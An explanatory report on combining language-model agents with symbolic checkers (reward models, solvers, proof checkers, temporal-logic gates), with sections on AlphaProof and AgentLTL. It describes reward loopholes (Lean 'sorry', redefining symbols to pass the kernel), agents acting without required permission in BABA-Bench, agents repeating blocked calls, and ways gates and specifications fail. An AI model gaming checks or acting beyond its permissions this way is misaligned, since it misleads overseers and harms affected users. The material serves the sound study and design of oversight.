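# Language-model agents combined with symbolic reasoning: how they work, what they make safer, and how they fail

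## Background: trained language models, symbolic reasoners and ways to join them

A language-model agent is a system that uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to choose actions over several steps. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to an outside program, for example to look up a flight or cancel a booking. The agent's trace is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results. Some developers pair the model with a symbolic component, a program that draws conclusions from explicit statements by fixed rules. Research on such pairings is called neuro-symbolic (or neurosymbolic) AI, and the systems are often called hybrids.

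Symbolic AI and neural networks come from separate traditions. Symbolic AI, which *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes as the prevalent approach from the 1950s through the 1980s, uses knowledge that people write down. Neural networks learn regularities from data, and no one writes these down as explicit rules. Combining the two is now common practice. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of the strongest current models already attach solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers to them, both in use and as a source of supervision during training. Symbolic rules are attractive for safety because people can read them and a program can apply them the same way every time.

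The running example is an airline's customer-service agent that a passenger asks to cancel a booking. The airline's policy, invented for this example, has four rules. Any passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, only passengers with flexible fares may cancel. Nobody may cancel after flying part of the trip. The agent must have the passenger's explicit yes before it cancels anything.

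### How reinforcement learning shapes the model

A language model first learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model then produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes responses with high rewards more probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a second network. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices, usually on the assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

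1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss and a wide gap means a near-certain choice. The language model then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the request, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over π's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves weight onto responses that were improbable under π₀. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because r rests on a limited sample of comparisons. Far from that sample its scores are unreliable, and an unrestrained model tends to end up with responses that score well and that no human judge would have picked.

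This objective has an exact solution. For each request, the best model gives response y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Training therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that may be tiny but is never zero. Suppose the starting model is asked to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel. It cancels anyway 10% of the time and refuses 90%, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher. With β at 0.5, training divides the odds of a wrongful cancellation by e⁴, about 55, and the probability drops to 0.2%. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about 200 wrongful cancellations in every 100,000 such requests. A smaller β would lower the figure further, but it would also give the model more room to exploit errors in r.

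The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reward model scores this case correctly and that training reaches the optimum. Marra and colleagues stress a further limitation, which is that human feedback acts mainly on behaviour. Rewarding the refusal does not ensure that any representation of "flexible fare" inside the model matches what the airline means by the term.

Where a program can check the result, developers don't need a reward model. A unit test can score code, and a comparison with the known answer can score arithmetic. For the airline agent, a script can compare the booking database after the conversation with the correct final state, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. These checks are easy to repeat and don't require an estimate of human preferences. However, they score only what they are written to test, so the database comparison would give full marks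 to an agent that read out another passenger's itinerary during the conversation.

A right answer also doesn't show that the model reached it in the right way. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both lead to the same decision, a network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights without being penalized in training. This confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights and so might not stop for pedestrians. In a more extreme example, a network must label three images of digits, and the only feedback is whether the first two labels add up to the third. Labelling every image 0 always satisfies this check. The airline agent could fail in a similar way. If every request to cancel a basic fare in training came more than 24 hours after purchase, an agent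 that refused them all would earn full reward, but it would then wrongly refuse a passenger who bought a basic fare an hour ago.

Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Rewards encourage compliance, but they permit trade-offs and don't guarantee compliance on future inputs. A separate decision layer can enforce a specification, which is a formal statement of what the agent must, may or must not do, by checking, restricting, repairing or rejecting what the model proposes. In reinforcement learning, this layer is called a shield, and it can also be used during training to keep the agent from causing harm as it learns.

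### Solvers, planners, proof checkers, rule engines and temporal logic

A solver determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. If an agent gives it the airline's rules, the facts "booked 30 hours ago, basic fare, nothing flown" and the claim "this passenger may cancel", the solver finds a contradiction, so the agent has to refuse. To prove that a passenger may cancel, the agent instead adds the claim that the passenger may *not* cancel and checks whether that leads to a contradiction. SAT solvers handle variables that are true or false, in some problems millions of them. SMT solvers add theories such as arithmetic, which is needed to check a rule about 24 hours.

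A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, given what each action requires and what it changes. For the passenger with a flexible fare, the plan might be to look up the booking, check the fare, ask for confirmation, cancel the booking and then issue the refund.

A proof checker reads a finished argument line by line and accepts it only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted step. For example, suppose the earlier lines state that holders of flexible fares who have not flown any of their flights may cancel, and that this passenger holds a flexible fare and has not flown any of their flights. The checker would then accept the line that this passenger may cancel. Another program or a person has to find the argument, so the checker can be small, which makes it easier to trust.

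A rule engine holds a list of if-then rules and applies those whose conditions match the facts. An example of a rule is "if the fare is basic and the booking is older than 24 hours, then refuse." The engine can also record which rules it applied. Whether that record explains a decision is a harder question, which arises with ATA, a system in which a rule engine makes the decision.

Temporal logic is a language rather than a program. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that people can state requirements on the order of events in a trace, and a program can then test the trace against them. Two requirements for the airline agent look alike and behave quite differently:

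- the agent does not cancel until the passenger has confirmed;
- a refund eventually follows every cancellation.

A premature cancellation breaks the confirmation requirement at an identifiable moment, so a gate (a fixed check that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs) can stop it. A missing refund has no such moment, because the refund may still come as long as the conversation continues. A program can report that it never came only once the conversation ends.

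Many of these reasoning problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly, and attaching exact probabilities to the facts makes them harder. Marra and colleagues reasonably object to the blanket conclusion that symbolic methods cannot scale, because approximate methods and helpful structure can make many problems tractable. Any modern solver can easily handle a dozen clauses about refunds.

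### What a guarantee covers

Two properties, soundness and completeness, describe how far one can rely on a checker. Let R be the formal rules, F the facts the checker receives, and *a* the statement "the agent may cancel this booking". The checker is sound if it approves *a* only when *a* is true in every situation in which all of R and F are true. It is complete if it approves *a* whenever *a* is true in all those situations. Neither property is enough alone, because a checker that rejects every cancellation is sound but useless, and one that approves every cancellation is complete but gives no protection.

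Designers of safety checks usually keep soundness and give up some completeness, often because they have to. For first-order logic, which can express rules about all bookings and all passengers, no program is sound, complete and certain to finish. In practice, a solver runs out of time and returns "unknown", so the designer must decide beforehand whether the agent then refuses, asks a person, or goes ahead and loses the guarantee.

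Soundness is defined in terms of R and F, not the airline's actual policy. Suppose an engineer encodes "within 24 hours of booking" as "within 24 hours of departure". The checker will then produce a valid proof that a passenger who bought a basic fare in March and flies tomorrow can cancel. Mistakes in translating natural language into a formal language are called errors of formalization, and they are the main difficulty for Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which turn written policy into logic.

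The facts can also be wrong. If the language model takes the fare type from the passenger's message, and the passenger wrongly writes "I have the flexible ticket", F contains a falsehood and the proof still succeeds. Reading the fare from the booking database removes that weakness, which is one reason it matters which program supplies each fact. The specification can be incomplete as well. If it mentions only the cancel call, an agent can move the passenger to a free ticket and refund the difference without breaking any rule.

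The checker did not malfunction in any of these cases. Marra and colleagues argue that a guarantee covers the user's intended requirement only if the specification captures that requirement faithfully and the model's computations respect the meaning of the symbols. They also say it is an open research problem to determine when guarantees on single components extend to a whole system of model, tools and surrounding software.

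### Ways to join the two

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* divides hybrid systems into three classes: those where learning serves reasoning, those where reasoning serves learning, and those where the two alternate. The best-known scheme, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six patterns, which *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* by Mättas, Järv and Tammet describes with examples. Kautz's notation uses square brackets to mark the part that works as a subroutine of the other. For an agent's safety, the useful question about any arrangement is which part controls the next step.

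The language model can be in control, with the symbolic component as one of its tools. The airline agent may call a fare-rule engine and act on the verdict. It may also skip the call, or cancel regardless of the verdict, so it can break policy even when the engine is sound. The closest of Kautz's patterns is Neuro[Symbolic], but the fit is loose. Mättas and colleagues reserve that pattern for networks whose architecture includes explicit reasoning steps, and argue that the original scheme doesn't cover ordinary tool calls. Few people were building such systems when *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sorted papers from leading conferences since 2011 into Kautz's categories. It lists 9 under Symbolic[Neuro] and none under Neuro[Symbolic].

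In the reverse arrangement, a fixed symbolic program is in control. It calls the model to interpret the passenger's message, then looks up the booking, applies the rules and sends the cancellation itself. This design is called Symbolic[Neuro], and the standard example is a game-playing program whose search procedure calls a neural network to evaluate positions. A gate also belongs in this category because the program controls whether a call runs and the model can only propose it, even though the model appears to be in charge of the conversation. The rules apply to all of the model's actions that must pass through the program, and only to those.

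In other hybrids, the parts work as peers. For example, a planner proposes steps, the language model discusses them with a passenger and reports the replies, and the planner revises the steps. Mättas and colleagues relate such loops mainly to Neuro|Symbolic, Kautz's pattern in which a neural stage feeds a symbolic one. How firmly the rules hold in these hybrids depends on what happens when the parts disagree.

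Last, the symbolic component may take part only in training. A rule engine scores thousands of simulated cancellations, the model learns from the scores, and the airline then deploys the model alone. Kautz's pattern is Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro. Such an agent is cheap to run and may be very reliable, but its reliability is of the statistical sort that the β calculation illustrated. The rules were a teacher, and no one is checking now. (Kautz's two remaining patterns are a network that takes in symbols and puts out symbols, which fits any plain language model, and a network whose predictions must fit a fixed symbolic schema.)

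Pasting the airline's policy into the model's instructions gives none of these protections, though companies often do something close to it. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) examines the practice on a commercial platform with which Luong Tuan is affiliated. The platform uses a formal catalogue of roles, business concepts and procedures to determine what text the model receives and which tools are available to it. Across 1,800 runs, in five industries and with three language models, agents with the catalogue did significantly better than agents without it at using the right business metrics and staying in role. So supplying rules as input does change behaviour. But the platform does not yet check the model's outputs against the catalogue, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal warn that an agent given perfect context can still produce output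 that violates it.

A review of neuro-symbolic agents by Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2026), published in *Computer Science Review*, gives a rough picture of where research effort goes. They started with 1,428 records from January 2020 to November 2025, removed 641 duplicates, screened the rest and kept 178 papers. Of these, 65% describe single agents and 35% describe multi-agent systems. They put explainability at 28% and meta-cognition, a system's monitoring of its own reasoning, at 5% (about nine papers, if the figure is right), and name both as gaps. However, the starting figure of 1,428 and both of these percentages seem to match those in an earlier review by Colelough and Regli, which covered 167 papers on neuro-symbolic AI in general, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in particular.

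### How wide is the term?

The review by Hakim and colleagues also shows how loosely people use the term "neuro-symbolic". It lists Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes about its failures, and MetaGPT, a team of language-model agents with assigned roles, as major neuro-symbolic frameworks, although its table of capabilities marks both as lacking symbolic reasoning.

The most active dispute is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it neuro-symbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. His main evidence is a 3,167-line file that is largely one if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He regards this as classical symbolic AI. He also considers any model that calls code neuro-symbolic. In a post on X that traeai reproduces, he says Claude Code has 53 symbolic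 tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Marcus concludes that the product is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling.

An obvious objection to this standard is that almost all software would meet it, since every program has branches. A web page that passes a question to a language model and shows an error message when the answer is empty contains an if-then rule, so it would count as a hybrid. One commenter on an earlier Marcus essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, mocked the reasoning as claiming victory because models do better with Python and Python is symbolic. Another replied that this missed the point, since Marcus's complaint was that leading figures had long dismissed the need for anything of the kind. The reply has some force as history, but it doesn't help with the definition. The claim that symbolic code accounts for the agent's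 success is weaker still. Line counts show only that the code is there, and Marcus reports no comparison of versions with and without it, which would be needed to support the claim.

Belle and Marcus (2026), who are sympathetic to neuro-symbolic AI, concede in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that the field is a "broad church". Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), who surveyed 90 studies of agents, complain that authors describe modern neural systems in terms that belong to older symbolic ones. They call this conceptual retrofitting.

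Mättas and colleagues use a much narrower definition. They require an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as logical rules, a query or a plan, and those operations must take a direct part in learning or inference. Tool calls and written-out chains of reasoning do not count by themselves. This definition is an improvement, but its boundary is still not sharp. It includes executable programs as symbolic representations, so an agent that writes a script and has an interpreter run it probably qualifies, which is fairly close to what Marcus said about calling code.

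A finding from inside the networks complicates things further. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the vectors that a network computes can be approximated by symbolic structures. They describe a sentence as a set of fillers in roles; for "cats chase dogs", *cats* is in the role of subject and *dogs* in that of object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the whole structure gets the encoding

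W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

in which ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b reshape the sum. McCoy and colleagues fitted such encodings to a network's own vectors, put them in place of the originals and watched whether the output changed. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, it barely did. Over six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the largest loss of accuracy was 2.36 percentage points. They could also edit the structure. After moving *clever* from one role to another in "The spy helped the clever poet", they got the output that belongs to "The clever spy helped the poet". Over 31 kinds of edit the average success rate was 0.903.

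McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic, partly because 0.903 is well short of 1. They do not go so far as to call a plain language model neuro-symbolic. The tasks were also narrow, and the researchers had to propose in advance which roles to look for. The difference matters in practice to anyone who wants an agent to keep to rules. If someone changes "flexible" to "basic" in a rule engine's facts, every rule that depends on the fare uses the new value every time, whereas about one in ten of the edits to GPT-OSS failed to have the intended effect. Nobody wrote the structures inside the network, so the airline also has no text to compare with its policy.

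From here on, a hybrid is a system in which a neural network and a separate symbolic component each do part of the work, in training, in operation or in both. The symbolic component must work from explicit statements about the task itself, such as who may cancel or what must happen before what. A branch that blocks a cancellation because the passenger has already flown qualifies, even in an ordinary programming language, because someone at the airline could check whether it matches the written policy. Code with 486 branch points does not qualify on that basis alone. The structures that McCoy and colleagues found do not qualify either, because they are not separate from the network.

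## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning against a proof checker

AlphaProof is a theorem prover from Google DeepMind in which a neural network proposes proof steps and a proof checker tests them. The checker, which accepts only valid proofs, also provides the reward during training. Google DeepMind announced the system in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described the method in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

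### Proof steps as moves in a game

The checker is part of Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. A proof starts with the statement as an open goal. The user then applies tactics, commands that turn a goal into simpler ones. For example, the goal might be to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The induction tactic replaces it with two goals, proving the claim for n = 0 and proving it for n + 1 assuming it holds for n. Further tactics prove both by calculation. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks the whole proof.

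AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the set of open goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. A network with about 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, proposes tactics with a probability for each, and estimates how good the position is. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the estimate predicts how many tactics remain. A position that needs four more tactics is worth about −4.

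The most probable tactic often leads nowhere, so AlphaProof also searches. Its tree search follows AlphaZero, the earlier program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. At each position, AlphaZero explores the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n(a) counts those that continued with a, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 16 times. On 12 of those visits it continued with a tactic of probability 0.6, and it has never tried another tactic of probability 0.1. The second term is 0.18 for the favourite and 0.4 for the untried tactic, so the search tries the new one unless the favourite is ahead by more than 0.22 on Q.

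This scheme needs one change for proofs, because induction leaves two goals and the search must prove both. The search therefore gives the split the value of its harder goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a co-author's blog post. If one goal needs one step and the other needs six, the split is worth about −6.

### Training on machine-translated problems

People have written far too few formal proofs to train such a network. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network trained on each verified proof, which enabled it to handle harder statements.

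Many of the 80 million statements were presumably poor translations, but this matters surprisingly little for training. In *DeepMind's latest*, a news article about the system, Hubert describes the learning as trial and error, and a badly translated problem still gave AlphaProof useful practice in finding out that something was wrong. AlphaProof was learning to prove things in Lean, and finding a short disproof of a false statement exercises the same skill.

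For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem, generating millions of variants and training on them until it can prove the original. Rute (2024), citing an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, gives as examples the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

This extra training takes days, but an attempt without it can take minutes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, reports a test of a slightly updated AlphaProof on 100 of them. With 1,000 simulations (passes of the tree search) per problem, AlphaProof proved 43.1%, and an attempt took about 3 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. With 16,000 simulations, it proved 48.7%, and an attempt took about 48 minutes.

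AlphaProof became known for its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate hybrid system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the result doesn't show that the systems could have worked from the original exam paper. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

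### Why the reward is hard to cheat

Unlike a reward model's score, Lean's result does not depend on how familiar a proof looks. If training pushes the network towards proofs that no mathematician would write, the ones Lean accepts are still valid. The network also gains nothing by sounding confident, and Lean does not miss false steps through fatigue, as a human grader might.

Some loopholes remain. Lean lets users fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", so an evaluation has to reject any proof that relies on it. A prover could also redefine a symbol in the surrounding code so that the kernel approves a proof of something other than the intended statement. *Formal Conjectures* uses separate checking tools and manual inspection to guard against this, and mentions a Lean bug, since fixed, that made an exploit possible. These loopholes can be handled like other software problems,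 but a wrong statement is harder to catch because Lean has nothing to compare it with.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers and h is the condition on n. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so AlphaProof would earn its reward by disproving it with one line of arithmetic. The statement is missing the conditions 0 < a and 0 < b. An extra condition can instead make the statement trivial to prove. Adding c < a by mistake, for example, would make cⁿ smaller than aⁿ, so the two sides could never be equal. Lean would then accept a proof of a few lines under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem,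 which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

Specialists make such mistakes regularly. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misstatements. In 48% of them, the author misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a condition, and in another 35% the author overlooked how Lean defines something. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. But in Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none.

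Sometimes the error is in the original text. Erdős Problem 728, one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. Both a and b must be larger than εn, for a given ε, and a + b must be larger than n + C·log n, for a given C. As worded, this is easy whenever ε is below 1, because setting b = n makes both products n!·a!, and any large enough a works. The corrected version also requires a + b to be smaller than n + C′·log n, for a second constant C′. If b = n, a must then be larger than εn but smaller than C′·log n, which is impossible for large n.

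*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first problem from the Erdős collection that people credited to an AI system working autonomously. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, which had started from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was valid, but the problem was vaguely worded, and it was at first unclear whether Erdős had meant the version that Aristotle proved. People had to settle that through discussion, and they now accept the problem as solved.

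AlphaProof has found a trivial solution to a misstated problem. Erdős Problem 918 concerns infinite graphs. One printed version requires every subgraph of a certain size to need exactly a countably infinite number of colours, while another requires at most that many. The "exactly" version has a trivial answer, because a subgraph with all its edges deleted needs only one colour. An internal draft in Lean forbade deleting edges, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version too, which helped expose the error.

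The maintainers now run AlphaProof on the collection partly to find misstatements, and that is mostly what they find when they inspect its proofs and disproofs by hand. This is a good use of a prover, but it only catches errors that make a statement easier to settle. A later audit of the 100 test statements found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than intended, and the other seven had changed in meaning but were still about as hard or harder.

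### Ordinary language and Lean since 2024

A year after AlphaProof's silver, an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems without a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without tools. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded the proofs and gave them 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Finding an Olympiad proof therefore no longer requires Lean, or translating the problems first.

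A month before OpenAI's result, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that developers could train models on long proofs, because "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". He turned out to be wrong, but solutions to research problems are still hard to grade. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a sweep of Erdős problems in which Google DeepMind had 200 candidate solutions graded and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It argues that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A Lean proof does rule out faulty reasoning, but a solution based on a misreading of the problem would still not be meaningfully correct, even if it were formalized perfectly.

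By 2026, the choice between the two approaches had largely disappeared, because general language models had learned to use Lean as a tool. *Formal Conjectures* compares several systems on the same 100 statements:

| System | Proved without feedback from Lean | Proved with Lean available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
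| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and inside AlphaProof Nexus | 22.2% | 66% |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | – | 48.7% |

In AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, Gemini sketches a proof, receives Lean's error messages and hands smaller goals to AlphaProof. The comparison puts the original AlphaProof at a disadvantage because it ran without its training on variants, and half of the statements are textbook results or small tests. Even so, feedback from the checker roughly doubled what the general models could prove. General models also do well on open questions. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave models 492 unproved conjectures about integer sequences and accepted only machine-checked proofs or disproofs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, compared with a reported 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at similar cost.

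### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization.

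OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had invalidated a central argument on which two of them depended, and it revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Proof checkers reliably catch sign errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority that Lean has not yet verified, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

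Lean also does not test whether a result is new or interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Erdős Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro had "solved" in January, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

OpenAI's earlier announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much depends on who writes the statement. The Lean proof targets a statement that *Formal Conjectures had* published beforehand, with only technical changes, so OpenAI's model could not word the claim in its own favour. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper.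 Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The compiled Lean code therefore does not verify the paper's argument, which nobody has machine-checked.

### Decisions without a theorem to prove

Even in mathematics, formal checking is not always enough. Many problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as the smallest number with a certain property. A solver could answer "the smallest number with that property" and easily prove it correct. *Formal Conjectures* says that Lean cannot judge whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, and leaves that judgment to mathematicians or to AI systems capable of it.

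The airline agent reaches this limit much sooner. An engineer could formalize the rules on fares, the 24-hour window and flights already flown, generate a million bookings, and reward the agent for each correct decision, much as Google DeepMind did with theorems. The rule about an explicit yes is harder to formalize, because someone has to decide whether "fine, whatever" counts. If a passenger asks for an exception because of a death in the family, no rule in the policy determines the correct answer.

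Mistranslation also does more harm here than it did to AlphaProof, which still learned how to prove things from a false theorem in its training set. If the engineer writes "departure" for "booking" in the 24-hour rule, the agent is rewarded for cancelling the wrong tickets, and it gets better at this with more training. The error is also harder to notice, because a wrongly approved cancellation looks like any other, whereas a three-line proof of a famous conjecture makes mathematicians suspicious at once.

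The airline can still formalize part of its standard, such as the order in which the agent must do things, and reward the agent for meeting that part. AgentLTL takes this approach, but the reward covers only what the airline has formalized.

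## AgentLTL: one set of temporal rules used for training and for checking

AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) is a language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls, with a program that checks traces against them. Elkoussy and Perez use the same rules to block calls while an agent runs and to compute a reward for training it.

AgentLTL aims to reward the procedure because an agent can reach the correct result by a bad procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. In 921 of 1,974 runs, the agent reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those 921 it broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

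### Rules about a trace

A rule in AgentLTL is a formula that is true or false of a whole trace. For example, G(search → F cite) means that always (G), if the agent searches, it eventually (F) cites something. The language is first-order, so rules can also range over the values that appear in a trace, such as bookings. The airline's rule about consent could look like this:

∀b: ¬cancel(b) W confirmed(b)

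For every booking b, the agent does not cancel b until the passenger has confirmed the cancellation. W stands for "weak until", which means the rule also holds if the passenger never confirms and the agent never cancels. Without the b, a passenger's confirmation for a flight to Rome would also permit the agent to cancel the same passenger's flight to Paris.

AgentLTL also has ready-made predicates for common patterns, but it is easy to pick the wrong one. Before(confirm, cancel) is true only if both events occur and the first confirmation comes before the first cancellation. So an agent that rightly refuses to cancel would break this rule, and an agent that gets one confirmation and then cancels two bookings would satisfy it.

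The trace must also show that the passenger consented, but it contains only tool calls. An engineer could add a tool that records consent or write a custom test for it.

### Six layers and one score

Each rule has a weight. The compliance score of a trace is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

so a trace that breaks nothing scores 1. Elkoussy and Perez tested this on synthetic tasks, in which the agent follows a written procedure using tools that do integer arithmetic and have names like "tool_a". A Python function carries out each procedure correctly, and AgentLTL derives the rules from the resulting trace. The rules fall into six layers, shown here with invented airline equivalents:

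| Layer | What a rule checks | Weight | Airline equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent took the right branch | 2 | Refund, not voucher |
| L2 | Arguments match the request | 1.5 | The passenger's booking number |
| L3 | The whole sequence is in order | 4 | Look up, confirm, cancel, refund |
| L4 | Two particular calls are in order | 3 | Confirm before cancelling |
| L5 | The number of calls is right | 3 | Exactly one refund |
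| L6 | All arguments are exactly right, including computed ones | 1 | The amount refunded |

L3, L4 and L5 carry about 73% of the total weight. L6 has the lowest weight so that one early arithmetic mistake, which can make every later argument wrong, doesn't greatly reduce the whole score. This weighting suits a test of procedure, but an airline would have to change it, because refunding €4,000 instead of €400 would carry the smallest penalty in the table.

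### What a gate can stop during a run

A gate can block a premature cancellation because that call would permanently break a rule. It cannot prevent a missing refund, because the agent could still make the refund at any point before the run ends. AgentLTL therefore enforces bans on tools, limits on the number of calls and "not until" rules while the agent is running, and checks "eventually" rules at the end. However, if the refund must follow within three calls of the cancellation, the program can detect a violation as soon as those calls have passed, although it cannot make the refund happen.

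Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) enforce more of these rules in *MENTOR*. Their gate treats ending the task as a call named "done" and blocks that call while a duty is still open. The airline agent then couldn't close the conversation before issuing the refund, though the passenger could still hang up. They warn that an agent may keep repeating a blocked call unless it is told what to do instead, so MENTOR suggests a call that would make progress.

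### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks built from 15 templates. Most tasks needed three to seven calls. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, according to *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dates from 2024. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, in this case 16. Each attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage

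Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Earlier methods needed a second network to estimate how good an attempt should be, and GRPO uses the group's average instead. It also limits how far the probability of an attempt can usefully move in one update, and it subtracts the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF. Elkoussy and Perez set β to 0.001, so the penalty did little to hold the model back.

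If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem for pass-or-fail rewards on long procedures, where almost every attempt fails at first. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes the same difficulty with temporal-logic goals for robots. The compliance score helps because it gives partial credit. However, a rule that all 16 attempts break lowers every reward by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged, so the model does not learn to follow that rule.

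The full reward is

R = 0.5·C + 0.25·Acc + 0.25·e^(−d)

Acc is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the trace is from the known correct one. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1 to d, and each right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

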